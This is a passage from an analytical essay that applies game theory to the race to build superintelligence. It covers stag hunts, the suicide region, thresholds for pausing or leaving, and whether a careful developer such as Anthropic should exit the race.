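The threshold is also only as accurate as the estimate of how much a player wants to win. Someone who thinks the winner would shape the whole future might value winning as highly as they fear extinction, which would put the threshold back at 50 per cent. So might an ageing leader who expects superintelligence to provide the medicine in Bostrom's models. The people making the choice may differ from most people, who would probably say that extinction is much worse than winning is good.

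### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

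A system able to defeat a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw itself falling behind might therefore attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A system that could overpower a rival superpower could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the means to take over their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

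If these dangers are serious enough, each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence to building it alone. Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the printed table gives the cooperator 2 and the defector 0, which would make cooperating the better choice even against a defector. Their argument works only if those two payoffs are swapped. With that correction, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival has a greater than one in nine chance of cooperating.

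The model from Abraham and colleagues has a similar cut-off. When *c* is 20, and *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 70*q* + 38(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 62*q* + 50(1 − *q*). Holding back is better once *q* is above 60 per cent. In general, *q* has to be greater than

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*,

which is 12/20 here. If the shared cost doubled to 40, a country would need to be only 30 per cent sure of its rival. A country that knows its rival will race can ignore the shared cost, but a country that merely suspects it can't. Governments and firms are usually in the second position.

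Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections can be imperfect as long as they make each side sure enough of the other. They expect a superintelligence project to need data centres too large to hide, though they admit this would change if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites. They see political will as a bigger obstacle than inspection technology.

They also describe a case in which a state rationally races. The United States is about to develop superintelligence. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence if it holds back. It regards being at China's mercy as just as bad as losing control, so it builds, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 per cent chance. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not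 build superintelligence.

That is a much more demanding standard than one in nine, and the state in the example doesn't value victory for its own sake. A state that wanted to dominate its rivals, not just survive, would need even more assurance. The case for calling the race a trust dilemma is therefore strongest for states motivated mainly by fear, and weaker for firms seeking profit and states whose leaders think they could use the technology to rule.

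### The suicide region

Tan, a finance scholar, rejects the idea that a large enough disaster would deter anyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that must each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and receives a prize *V* if the system is safe. If it isn't safe, both states suffer ruin at a cost of *D*. With π as the chance that the system is safe, the payoffs in a winner-takes-all race are:

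- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the state that deploys first;
- −(1 − π)*D* for the other state.

The loss from ruin is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by deploying.

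Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, ruin means a loss of 500, and the prize is 100. The state that deploys first can expect −30 (80 − 100 − 10) and the other can expect −100, so each would rather be first. The suicide region covers every prize between 12.5, above which deploying first is better than following, and 137.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. A worse disaster widens this range. If ruin meant a loss of 1,000, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 262.5.

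An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to the US and Chinese governments. In its account, both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys, which would be worth 0 to each. With that included, and assuming that two states in a rush are equally likely to deploy first, the payoffs in the example are:

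| What the state does | Its rival holds back | Its rival rushes to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −100 |
| Rushes to deploy | −30 | −65 |

This game is a stag hunt, as is the game for every prize in the suicide region, because the region consists of the prizes for which deploying first is worse than nobody deploying but better than following. If the prize were 200, above the region's upper limit, deploying alone would bring 50, more than if nobody deployed, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A worse disaster enlarges the suicide region by turning prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts, in which an agreement is easier to keep.

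So Tan describes the same kind of game as Katzke and Futerman, but they make different predictions about the players. Tan says that his result differs from the one in Abraham and colleagues' report because he models a race already under way, in which each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted. If that description is right, only the right-hand column matters, and racing is rational. But Tan is assuming that the rival will accelerate, and the fact that *D* cancels does not support that assumption.

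Tan writes that if a state could verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy, it could stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the danger properly. He expects this to fail near the end of the race, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. By his formula, the loser's share in the example would have to be about 48 per cent to align deployment with the two states' joint interests, which is close to abolishing the race.

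The loss from ruin cancels out only if the two states' systems are equally dangerous. A state that thinks its own system is safer has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example, a state that believed its rival's system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its own an 80 per cent chance would gain an extra 50 by leading. If both states believed this about each other, both would hurry, and at least one of them would be wrong. A state that was certain its rival's system was safe would do better to wait, since waiting would be worth 0 and leading −30. Anyone who argues that careful developers should race has to show that they are safer, and by how much.

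Tan also presents the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, when researchers were warning of extinction, as consistent with his model. It is, but it is also consistent with a stag hunt, where two players who distrust each other will race too. Watching developers race therefore can't show which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point that people can race hard even when it isn't clear that going fast is in their own selfish interest.

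### How a lead changes the answer

The worked examples so far assume the two sides are equally advanced. The model by Roussel and colleagues allows one state to be ahead, with separate thresholds for the leader and the follower. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *w* for losing safely, where *w* is the winner's advantage. It gets −*C* if the winner loses control of its superintelligence. The chance of losing control is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

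Racing also makes a state more likely to win. The model measures this advantage by

*b* = (1 − *s*)/σ,

where *s* is the chance that a racer's system stays under control (0.85) and σ is a measure of uncertainty. Let *u* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ [*w*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *u* − 1.

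If its rival races, the state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ [*sw*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × *u* − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race between equals, with *w* = 1, *u* = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, *b* is 1.5. If the rival pauses, the threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. If the rival races, it is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. So a state should match a rival's pause once it thinks catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as a win is good, but pause against a racing rival only if it thinks catastrophe would be 8.9 times as bad. The table also covers a leader, which would win 80 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and its follower.

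| Position | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races | Chance of winning when pausing against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 1.6 | 8.9 | 18% |
| Leader | 0.04 | 2.9 | 47% |
| Follower | 3.1 | 14.8 | 5% |

The last column shows why pausing alone can be rational in this model but never in the others. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, nobody loses control. When two equal states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses, the risk falls to about 12 per cent, because the pausing state has an 18 per cent chance of winning. A developer that abstains can't reduce the danger this way, so none of these thresholds applies to it.

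Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race.
- In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.
- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

Two equal states are in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above 8.9. The leader and follower in the table both race when *C* is below 2.9. The leader would match a pause, but the follower would race whatever the leader did. They are in Subversion between 2.9 and 3.1, and both pause above 3.1.

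If *C* is 5, two equal states need to trust each other, but a leader and follower with this gap between them don't. The leader would pause even if the follower raced, and once the leader has paused, the follower does best to pause too. A clear lead can therefore replace a treaty, as long as the leader is worried enough to pause. Both states also have to know how large the gap is, and Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about that for later work.

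### How far to trust these thresholds

The thresholds move a good deal when the inputs change. These figures are for equal states.

| Change to the model | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

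Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one side always wins in the formulas, so σ measures how far luck can outweigh capability and speed. A state gains less by racing when luck matters more.

In the bottom row, doubling the risk makes it easier to justify matching a rival's pause, as one would expect, but oddly makes it much harder to justify pausing while the rival races. This happens because the model uses the same number for danger and speed. A racer that takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost, which leaves a pausing state with only about a 5 per cent chance of winning. In reality, some safety measures take little time and some reckless shortcuts save little. Anyone using the model for a particular developer should estimate danger and speed separately.

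The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the model requires an estimate of the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, not of the overall danger from AI. The assumption that a pause removes all the risk also favours restraint.

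When the winner takes everything, losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse catastrophe is than subordination to a rival. A government that considered subordination as bad as extinction would set *C* to zero and race in all three positions in the first table. Katzke and Futerman also treat the two as equally bad, but their game is a stag hunt because mutual restraint leaves both states independent. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins after a mutual pause. A lasting ban on superintelligence is closer to Katzke and Futerman's game, and a six-month delay is closer to Roussel and colleagues'.

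Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as worse than they once did. They point to the 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, to opinion polls, and to the safety institutes that several countries have set up since. Their plain-language summary, *The Selfish Moratorium*, published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the model as proof that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but doesn't predict that one will happen. It adds that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk. In one of the polls, 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, but that doesn't show whether their government thinks losing control would be twice or ten times as bad as winning would be good.

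## Estimating how much danger one withdrawal removes

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can benefit from pausing alone because it may still win, and its system would then be safe. An abstainer can't win, so whether leaving serves its interests depends on how much safer the remaining developers become once it has gone. If they become no safer, it has given up its chance of winning and still faces the same danger.

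### What an exit has to achieve

Roussel and colleagues don't consider a full exit, so the formula below is an extension of their payoffs and not a result of theirs. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *w* and a catastrophe −*C*, and a racer keeps control with probability *s*. Let *P* be the developer's chance of winning if it stays and everyone races. Staying is then worth

*Psw* + *s*(1 − *w*) − (1 − *s*)*C*.

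If the developer leaves, a rival is certain to win. Call the rival's chance of keeping control after the exit *s′*. Leaving is worth

*s′*(1 − *w*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*.

When *s′* is greater than *s*, leaving is at least as good as staying if

*C* ≥ *Psw*/(*s′* − *s*) − (1 − *w*).

When *s′* equals *s*, no value of *C* is large enough to justify leaving. Leaving doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, so even someone who thinks catastrophe would be a million times as bad as winning would be good gains nothing by it.

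The table gives the values of *C* that would justify leaving when a racer has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

| The developer's position | Exit cuts the rival's risk to 10% | Exit cuts it to 5% | Exit cuts it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival, winner takes all | 8.5 | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | 13.6 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Follower with a 20% chance of winning | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
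| Level with the rival, winner's advantage 0.7 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The leader had the lowest threshold for pausing against a racer and the follower had the highest, but the order is reversed for leaving. A leader that pauses will often win anyway, but one that leaves gives up a likely victory, while a follower that leaves gives up very little. The table assumes that a leader's exit and a follower's exit would have the same effect on the rival, which is doubtful.

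The formula also treats an abstainer as no worse off than a loser. A firm that would survive coming second but go bankrupt by leaving has to add the harm of bankruptcy. If that harm is 0.2 on the same scale, the threshold rises from 8.5 to 12.5. Someone who doesn't care who wins (*w* = 0) should favour the exit if it lowers the danger at all. Many members of the public may be in roughly that position.

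### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Estimating *s′* requires some theory of how much care the remaining developers would take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer one. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
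- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- That AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

*e* measures the teams' enmity, which plays the same role as the winner's advantage. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is close to zero, skipping precautions decides the race, and in the only equilibrium every team takes none.

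In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a full enemy (*C* is zero in Roussel and colleagues' notation). A full enemy would therefore never leave the race, however much safer its exit made everyone else. Anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than a rival's victory can use the model to predict how careful the other teams would be, but would need to supply their own value for *C*.

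How careful the teams are depends on what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium in three conditions.

In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also adds ε to the risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

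With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

In the **public information** case, every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. At that level, the runner-up would lose as much from the extra risk as it would gain by overtaking.

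### When one team fewer makes the others safer

Removing a team usually lowers the risk, especially when there are few teams to begin with. The figures below follow from the model's formulas, with µ at 2 and full enmity. The last column applies the exit formula to them, assuming that the departing team would otherwise have raced like the rest.

| Information | Teams | Risk before the exit | Risk after it | *C* needed to justify leaving |
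|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 4 | 60% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Private | 5 to 4 | 67% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Public | 5 to 4 | 67% | 61% | 1.1 |
| None | 3 to 2 | 33% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Private | 3 to 2 | 50% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Public | 3 to 2 | 53% | 42% | 1.4 |

These thresholds are far below 8.5 because the teams in the model take enormous risks, and one withdrawal can therefore remove a lot of danger. Few people think the real risk is 60 per cent, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

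At lower enmity, leaving can be better than staying even when *C* is zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff in the model. It adds the team's one-in-*n* chance of winning to 1 − *e* times the chance that another team wins, then multiplies the sum by the chance of a safe outcome. With five teams, no information, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, a team's expected payoff is 0.24 if all five stay and 0.25 if it leaves. If another team leaves instead, its payoff is 0.31, so each team would prefer that another team leave.

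Fewer teams are usually safer, but a larger field can be safer when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own strength. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 1.6 to 3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

With public information, it matters a great deal which team leaves. Suppose three full enemies have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2.

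| Who leaves | The winner's lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 70% |
| The weakest team | 0.3 | 70% |
| The runner-up | 0.8 | 20% |
| The leader | 0.5 | 50% |

The weakest team's exit does not change the risk, because the leader was never worried about that team. The runner-up's exit removes most of the danger. If the weakest team's capability were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the leader's exit would raise the risk to 90 per cent, because it would leave two closely matched teams competing.

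Public information is probably the condition closest to today's race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were effectively ignorant even of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now publish test results and watch each other's releases. In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, although public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

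Reducing enmity can lower the risk more than removing a competitor. With five teams and µ at 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80 to 60 per cent with no information, from 83 to 72 with private information and from 83 to 67 with public information. Removing one of the five teams with enmity still at 1 cuts the risk by only three to five percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and mergers. A developer that wants to leave might therefore do more good by merging with a rival than by closing down, as long as the merger didn't make the combined team more reckless.

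### The replacement argument

All the teams in the model are equally careful by temperament and differ only in capability. But the best-known argument against leaving is that if a careful developer stops, someone less careful wins, which depends on some teams being more careful than others.

Anthropic publicly justifies its existence with this argument. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, describes developing a technology the company considers dangerous as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. It adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

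Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives more detailed reasons. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. The company also wanted an organisation with the experience to put new safety research into real products quickly.

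Anthropic applied the argument to pausing in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It argued that a lone pause could leave everyone worse off if competitors carried on without strong protections, because the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic used this reasoning when it dropped its earlier pledge to pause, a change that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates to 24 February 2026. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

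The strength of the argument depends on the developer's chance of winning and on how much safer it is than the others. Suppose five developers are equally likely to win. One has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and each of the others has a 15 per cent chance. The overall risk is 14 per cent. If the safer developer leaves and the others don't change, the risk rises to 15 per cent.

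In general, the exit lowers the danger only if the other developers' risk falls by more than

*P* × (their risk − the careful developer's risk),

which is one percentage point here. If the careful developer were half of a two-firm race and three times as safe as its rival, with a risk of 5 per cent against 15, the rival's risk would have to fall by more than five points. The replacement argument is therefore much stronger for a leading developer with a clear safety advantage than for one of several similar firms.

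Leaving would also end whatever the careful developer does to make the others safer. If they copy its methods or follow its example, the risk they pose might rise after it leaves. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because it can hold even if the company has only a small chance of coming first.

The argument also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic's *Core views* describes a range of possibilities. In the optimistic ones, existing methods nearly suffice, so it matters less who wins. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so a careful winner would be about as dangerous as a careless one. Anthropic says its role would then be to raise the alarm, and perhaps to help halt AI progress. Replacing a careful developer with a careless one does the most harm in the cases between these extremes, where the developer's care determines whether the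 result is success or disaster.

### Pressure and diffusion

A careful developer that joins a race gives every other developer one more competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with µ at 2 and full enmity, removing one of five teams lowers the risk by about a tenth when information is private or public. If the other developers in the example above responded in the same proportion, their 15 per cent risk would fall by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than the one point lost by removing the careful developer. The margin is too small for a confident conclusion either way, but the example shows that being somewhat safer than the competition isn't enough to justify joining them.

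Frontier developers also spread what they learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a leading one, or steal the leading model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three out of five, where five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A less careful rival could thus acquire much of a careful developer's capability without its precautions. In 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. Withholding research does little, however, to stop a competitor from learning from a product on sale.

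The comparison so far also assumes that the race ends when someone wins. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, since the loser may go on to build its own system. Suppose each system carries an independent 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If two developers both build one, the total risk is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent. If one leaves, the risk is 15 per cent, even if the other takes no more care than before. With five developers, one exit lowers the total from 56 to 48 per cent. An exit can therefore reduce the danger here even when *s′* equals *s*. A careful winner would offset the risk from later systems only if it could protect the world from them or prevent rivals from building them.

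### How much winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much a developer gives up by not winning. They challenge the view that a state should race because the first to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

They doubt that one more step in capability would be enough for a country to dominate others. It might need to be many steps ahead, and distillation and theft make such a lead hard to keep. A rival might also attack the country's data centres before its lead grew that large. Very fast progress, in which AI systems improve AI systems, could produce a large lead, but it would also make the government more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it couldn't use that AI to dominate other countries.

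A smaller winner's advantage makes leaving easier to justify. In a race between equals where an exit cuts the rival's risk from 15 to 10 per cent, lowering *w* from 1 to 0.4 reduces the value of *C* needed to justify leaving from 8.5 to 2.8. The rival should also be less desperate to win, as long as it too sees the prize as smaller. But doubts that the winner would dominate totally apply mainly to states, because a firm can lose most of its customers to a competitor only a few months ahead.

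Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with a table of payoffs that starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

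That is true only in the strict sense. With these numbers, if the rival holds back, a player gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse, so any doubt about the rival would make it the better choice. Their argument depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They consider a rival that is certain to race whatever happens unrealistic, so they take no position on what to do about one, though this is the case an abstainer most fears.

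Their evidence for this included low government investment in frontier AI, the movement of researchers between countries and the number of leading models that anyone could download. They wrote in July 2025, a year before the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the pressure to keep up.

### Whether care lasts

A developer that joins the race carefully may no longer be careful by the time it wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information condition, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead and its enmity towards the other teams. A team with a comfortable lead takes precautions but drops them as a rival closes in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* likewise attributes unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only to players' attitudes to risk.

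In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revised policy as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He may be right that a rigid promise would have made the world no safer. Even so, outsiders estimating Anthropic's risk in the final stage of a race can now rely less on its promises. If the careful developer in the five-firm example would take a 14 per cent risk instead of 10, its exit would have to lower the others' risk by only 0.2 points to make the world safer.

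Competition also reduces the value of the safety research that is supposed to justify staying. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a test has little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping after a bad result. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

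Solving the technical problem also would not remove the risks of a coup or a preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Where these dangers make up most of the risk, it matters less whether the winner is technically careful.

### Evidence that would settle it

For a particular developer, the most useful evidence would concern the following:

- **Its effect on the leader's pace.** If the leading developer has repeatedly shortened its safety testing when this developer was about to release a model, the exit should help. If the leader responds mainly to someone else, it probably won't.
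- **Its safety compared with that of its rivals.** Independent testers would have to examine every developer's systems and working practices in the same way, including during the rush before a launch. Written policies are weaker evidence, since companies can rewrite them.
- **The destination of its staff, computing power and customers.** If they all went to the least careful competitor, that competitor would become more likely to win and the average risk would rise.
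- **The use others make of its safety research.** Rivals may already have adopted its methods, and its researchers may be able to continue without building frontier models themselves.
- **What happens after the first success.** If several developers would each go on to build a dangerous system, having one fewer builder is valuable in itself.

How precisely a developer must estimate the effect of its withdrawal depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. A developer might have a 20 per cent chance of winning a winner-takes-all race in which everyone takes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it rates catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good, its exit must lower the risk by 8.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. An effect that large might be visible in rivals' behaviour. If it rates catastrophe 50 times as bad, the risk needs to fall by only about a third of a point, which nobody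 could measure. The developer would then have to rely on much rougher evidence about whether its departure would make the others more careful or less.

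## Predicting how rivals respond over time

Developers in an AI race can watch each other and change course, whereas a payoff table models the race as a single choice that both make at the same moment and can't take back. If one developer pauses, rivals may notice and either pause too or take advantage, and the first developer can start again once it sees what they have done. Holding back can therefore work even when the table shows it to be a bad choice, but it can also fail when the table shows it to be safe, if a rival has time to pull ahead before anyone notices.

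### A race that could end in any round

Abraham and colleagues turn their model of two countries into a repeated game. In each round, both countries choose whether to hold back or race. With probability 1 − *p*, one of them develops AGI in that round, which ends the game and brings the payoffs described earlier. With probability *p*, neither does, and each country collects an interim return, such as the benefit of better but ordinary AI, before they choose again. The interim return is *h* for each country if both held back, *m* for each if both raced, and *a* for a country that raced alone.

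Suppose both countries answer a first breach by racing forever, as in the repeated version of Grace's table. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Restraint is stable if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*h* − *m*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*a* − *m*).

The left-hand side is the loss from breaking out. The country bears the shared cost of a hasty AGI, *c*, and its interim return changes from *h* to *m* for as long as the game lasts. The right-hand side is the gain, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round, plus one round's extra return from racing alone.

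The table below uses the less dangerous version of the earlier example (*A* = 100, *B* = 40, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 6), in which racing was dominant in a single round. The interim returns are 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 4 for racing alone.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Loss from breaking out | Gain from breaking out | Is restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 3.1 | Yes |
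| 10% | 15 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 50% | 7 | 7.5 | No |
| 80% | 6.3 | 10.2 | No |

The large losses in the top rows depend on mutual restraint returning more each round than mutual racing. If mutual racing returned 2 a round and mutual restraint only 1, restraint would be unstable at every value of *p*, because permanent racing would hardly be a punishment. Firms whose income depends on releasing better models may be closer to this case, although accidents from careless development could also lower their income.

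The restraint of patient players in Grace's repeated game is an example of the folk theorem, which applies when nobody knows which round will be the last. AGI weakens this result because its arrival ends the game, so a country that breaks out in the winning round never faces retaliation. In this model, *p* replaces δ, and *p* will probably fall as AGI gets closer, however patient the two countries are.

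Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant and list this among the model's limitations. If both countries can foresee a round in which *p* will be too low, restraint may also fail in the rounds before it. Each expects the other to race in that round whatever happens, so neither has much to lose by racing one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each round before that. A large enough shared cost prevents this by making even the last round a stag hunt, as happens when *c* is 20.

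Root also finds that repeated play increases instability in his model of the United States and China. So do the option of striking first and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Cooperation can become possible once he adds dangers to both countries that build up over time.

### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish line. A firm that races adds one unit of capability per unit of time. As safety research and institutions improve, the level of capability they can make safe rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. A racing firm therefore outpaces this safety threshold, while a firm that advances at speed *g* stays level with it. Fudenberg and Koh call advancing at speed *g* pacing.

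The danger depends only on the more capable firm, and there is no risk until that firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold. Both firms then face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits. The hazard may grow as the leader rises further above the threshold. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

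Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- **Racing** means going at full speed whatever happens.
- **Pacing** depends on a firm's position. A follower races until it catches up. A leader slows down at whatever moment suits it best and lets the follower draw level. Tied firms race if they are below the threshold, advance at speed *g* if they are level with it, and pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much.

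Their main result, Theorem 1, depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, possibly rising, hazard.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

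In these equilibria, each firm bases its decisions only on the current capabilities and threshold, and its strategy is a best response from every position.

Both cutoffs compare the hazard with the extra profit growth from racing. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this lower cutoff, racing together is worth more than pacing together, and no promise to pace will last. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does, so β drops out and the leader's extra growth from racing is (1 − *g*)α.

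Firms whose profits are growing fast will tolerate a high risk of disaster. If racing together instead of pacing added 50 percentage points a year to profit growth, joint pacing would be stable only if the chance of disaster within a year were at least 39 per cent.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then gain less by racing. Patience helps too, but only if the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, neither cutoff depends on how patient the firms are.

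### What a leader gains or loses by slowing first

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and *g* = 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm discounts the future at 30 per cent a year, the effective hazard is 9 per cent a year, and the cutoffs are 5 and 10 per cent a year.

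The leader starts at the safety threshold, with a lead over its rival equal to one year of racing. If it slows to speed *g*, the rival catches up in two years. The table also includes the value of joint pacing for two firms that are already tied.

| What happens | Value per unit of the firm's initial profit | In years of its initial profit |
|---|---|---|
| Tied firms pace together | 0.40 | 4.00 |
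| The leader slows, the rival catches up, and both then pace | 0.370 | 3.70 |
| Both race | 0.3448 | 3.45 |
| The leader slows, the rival catches up, and both then race | 0.3396 | 3.40 |

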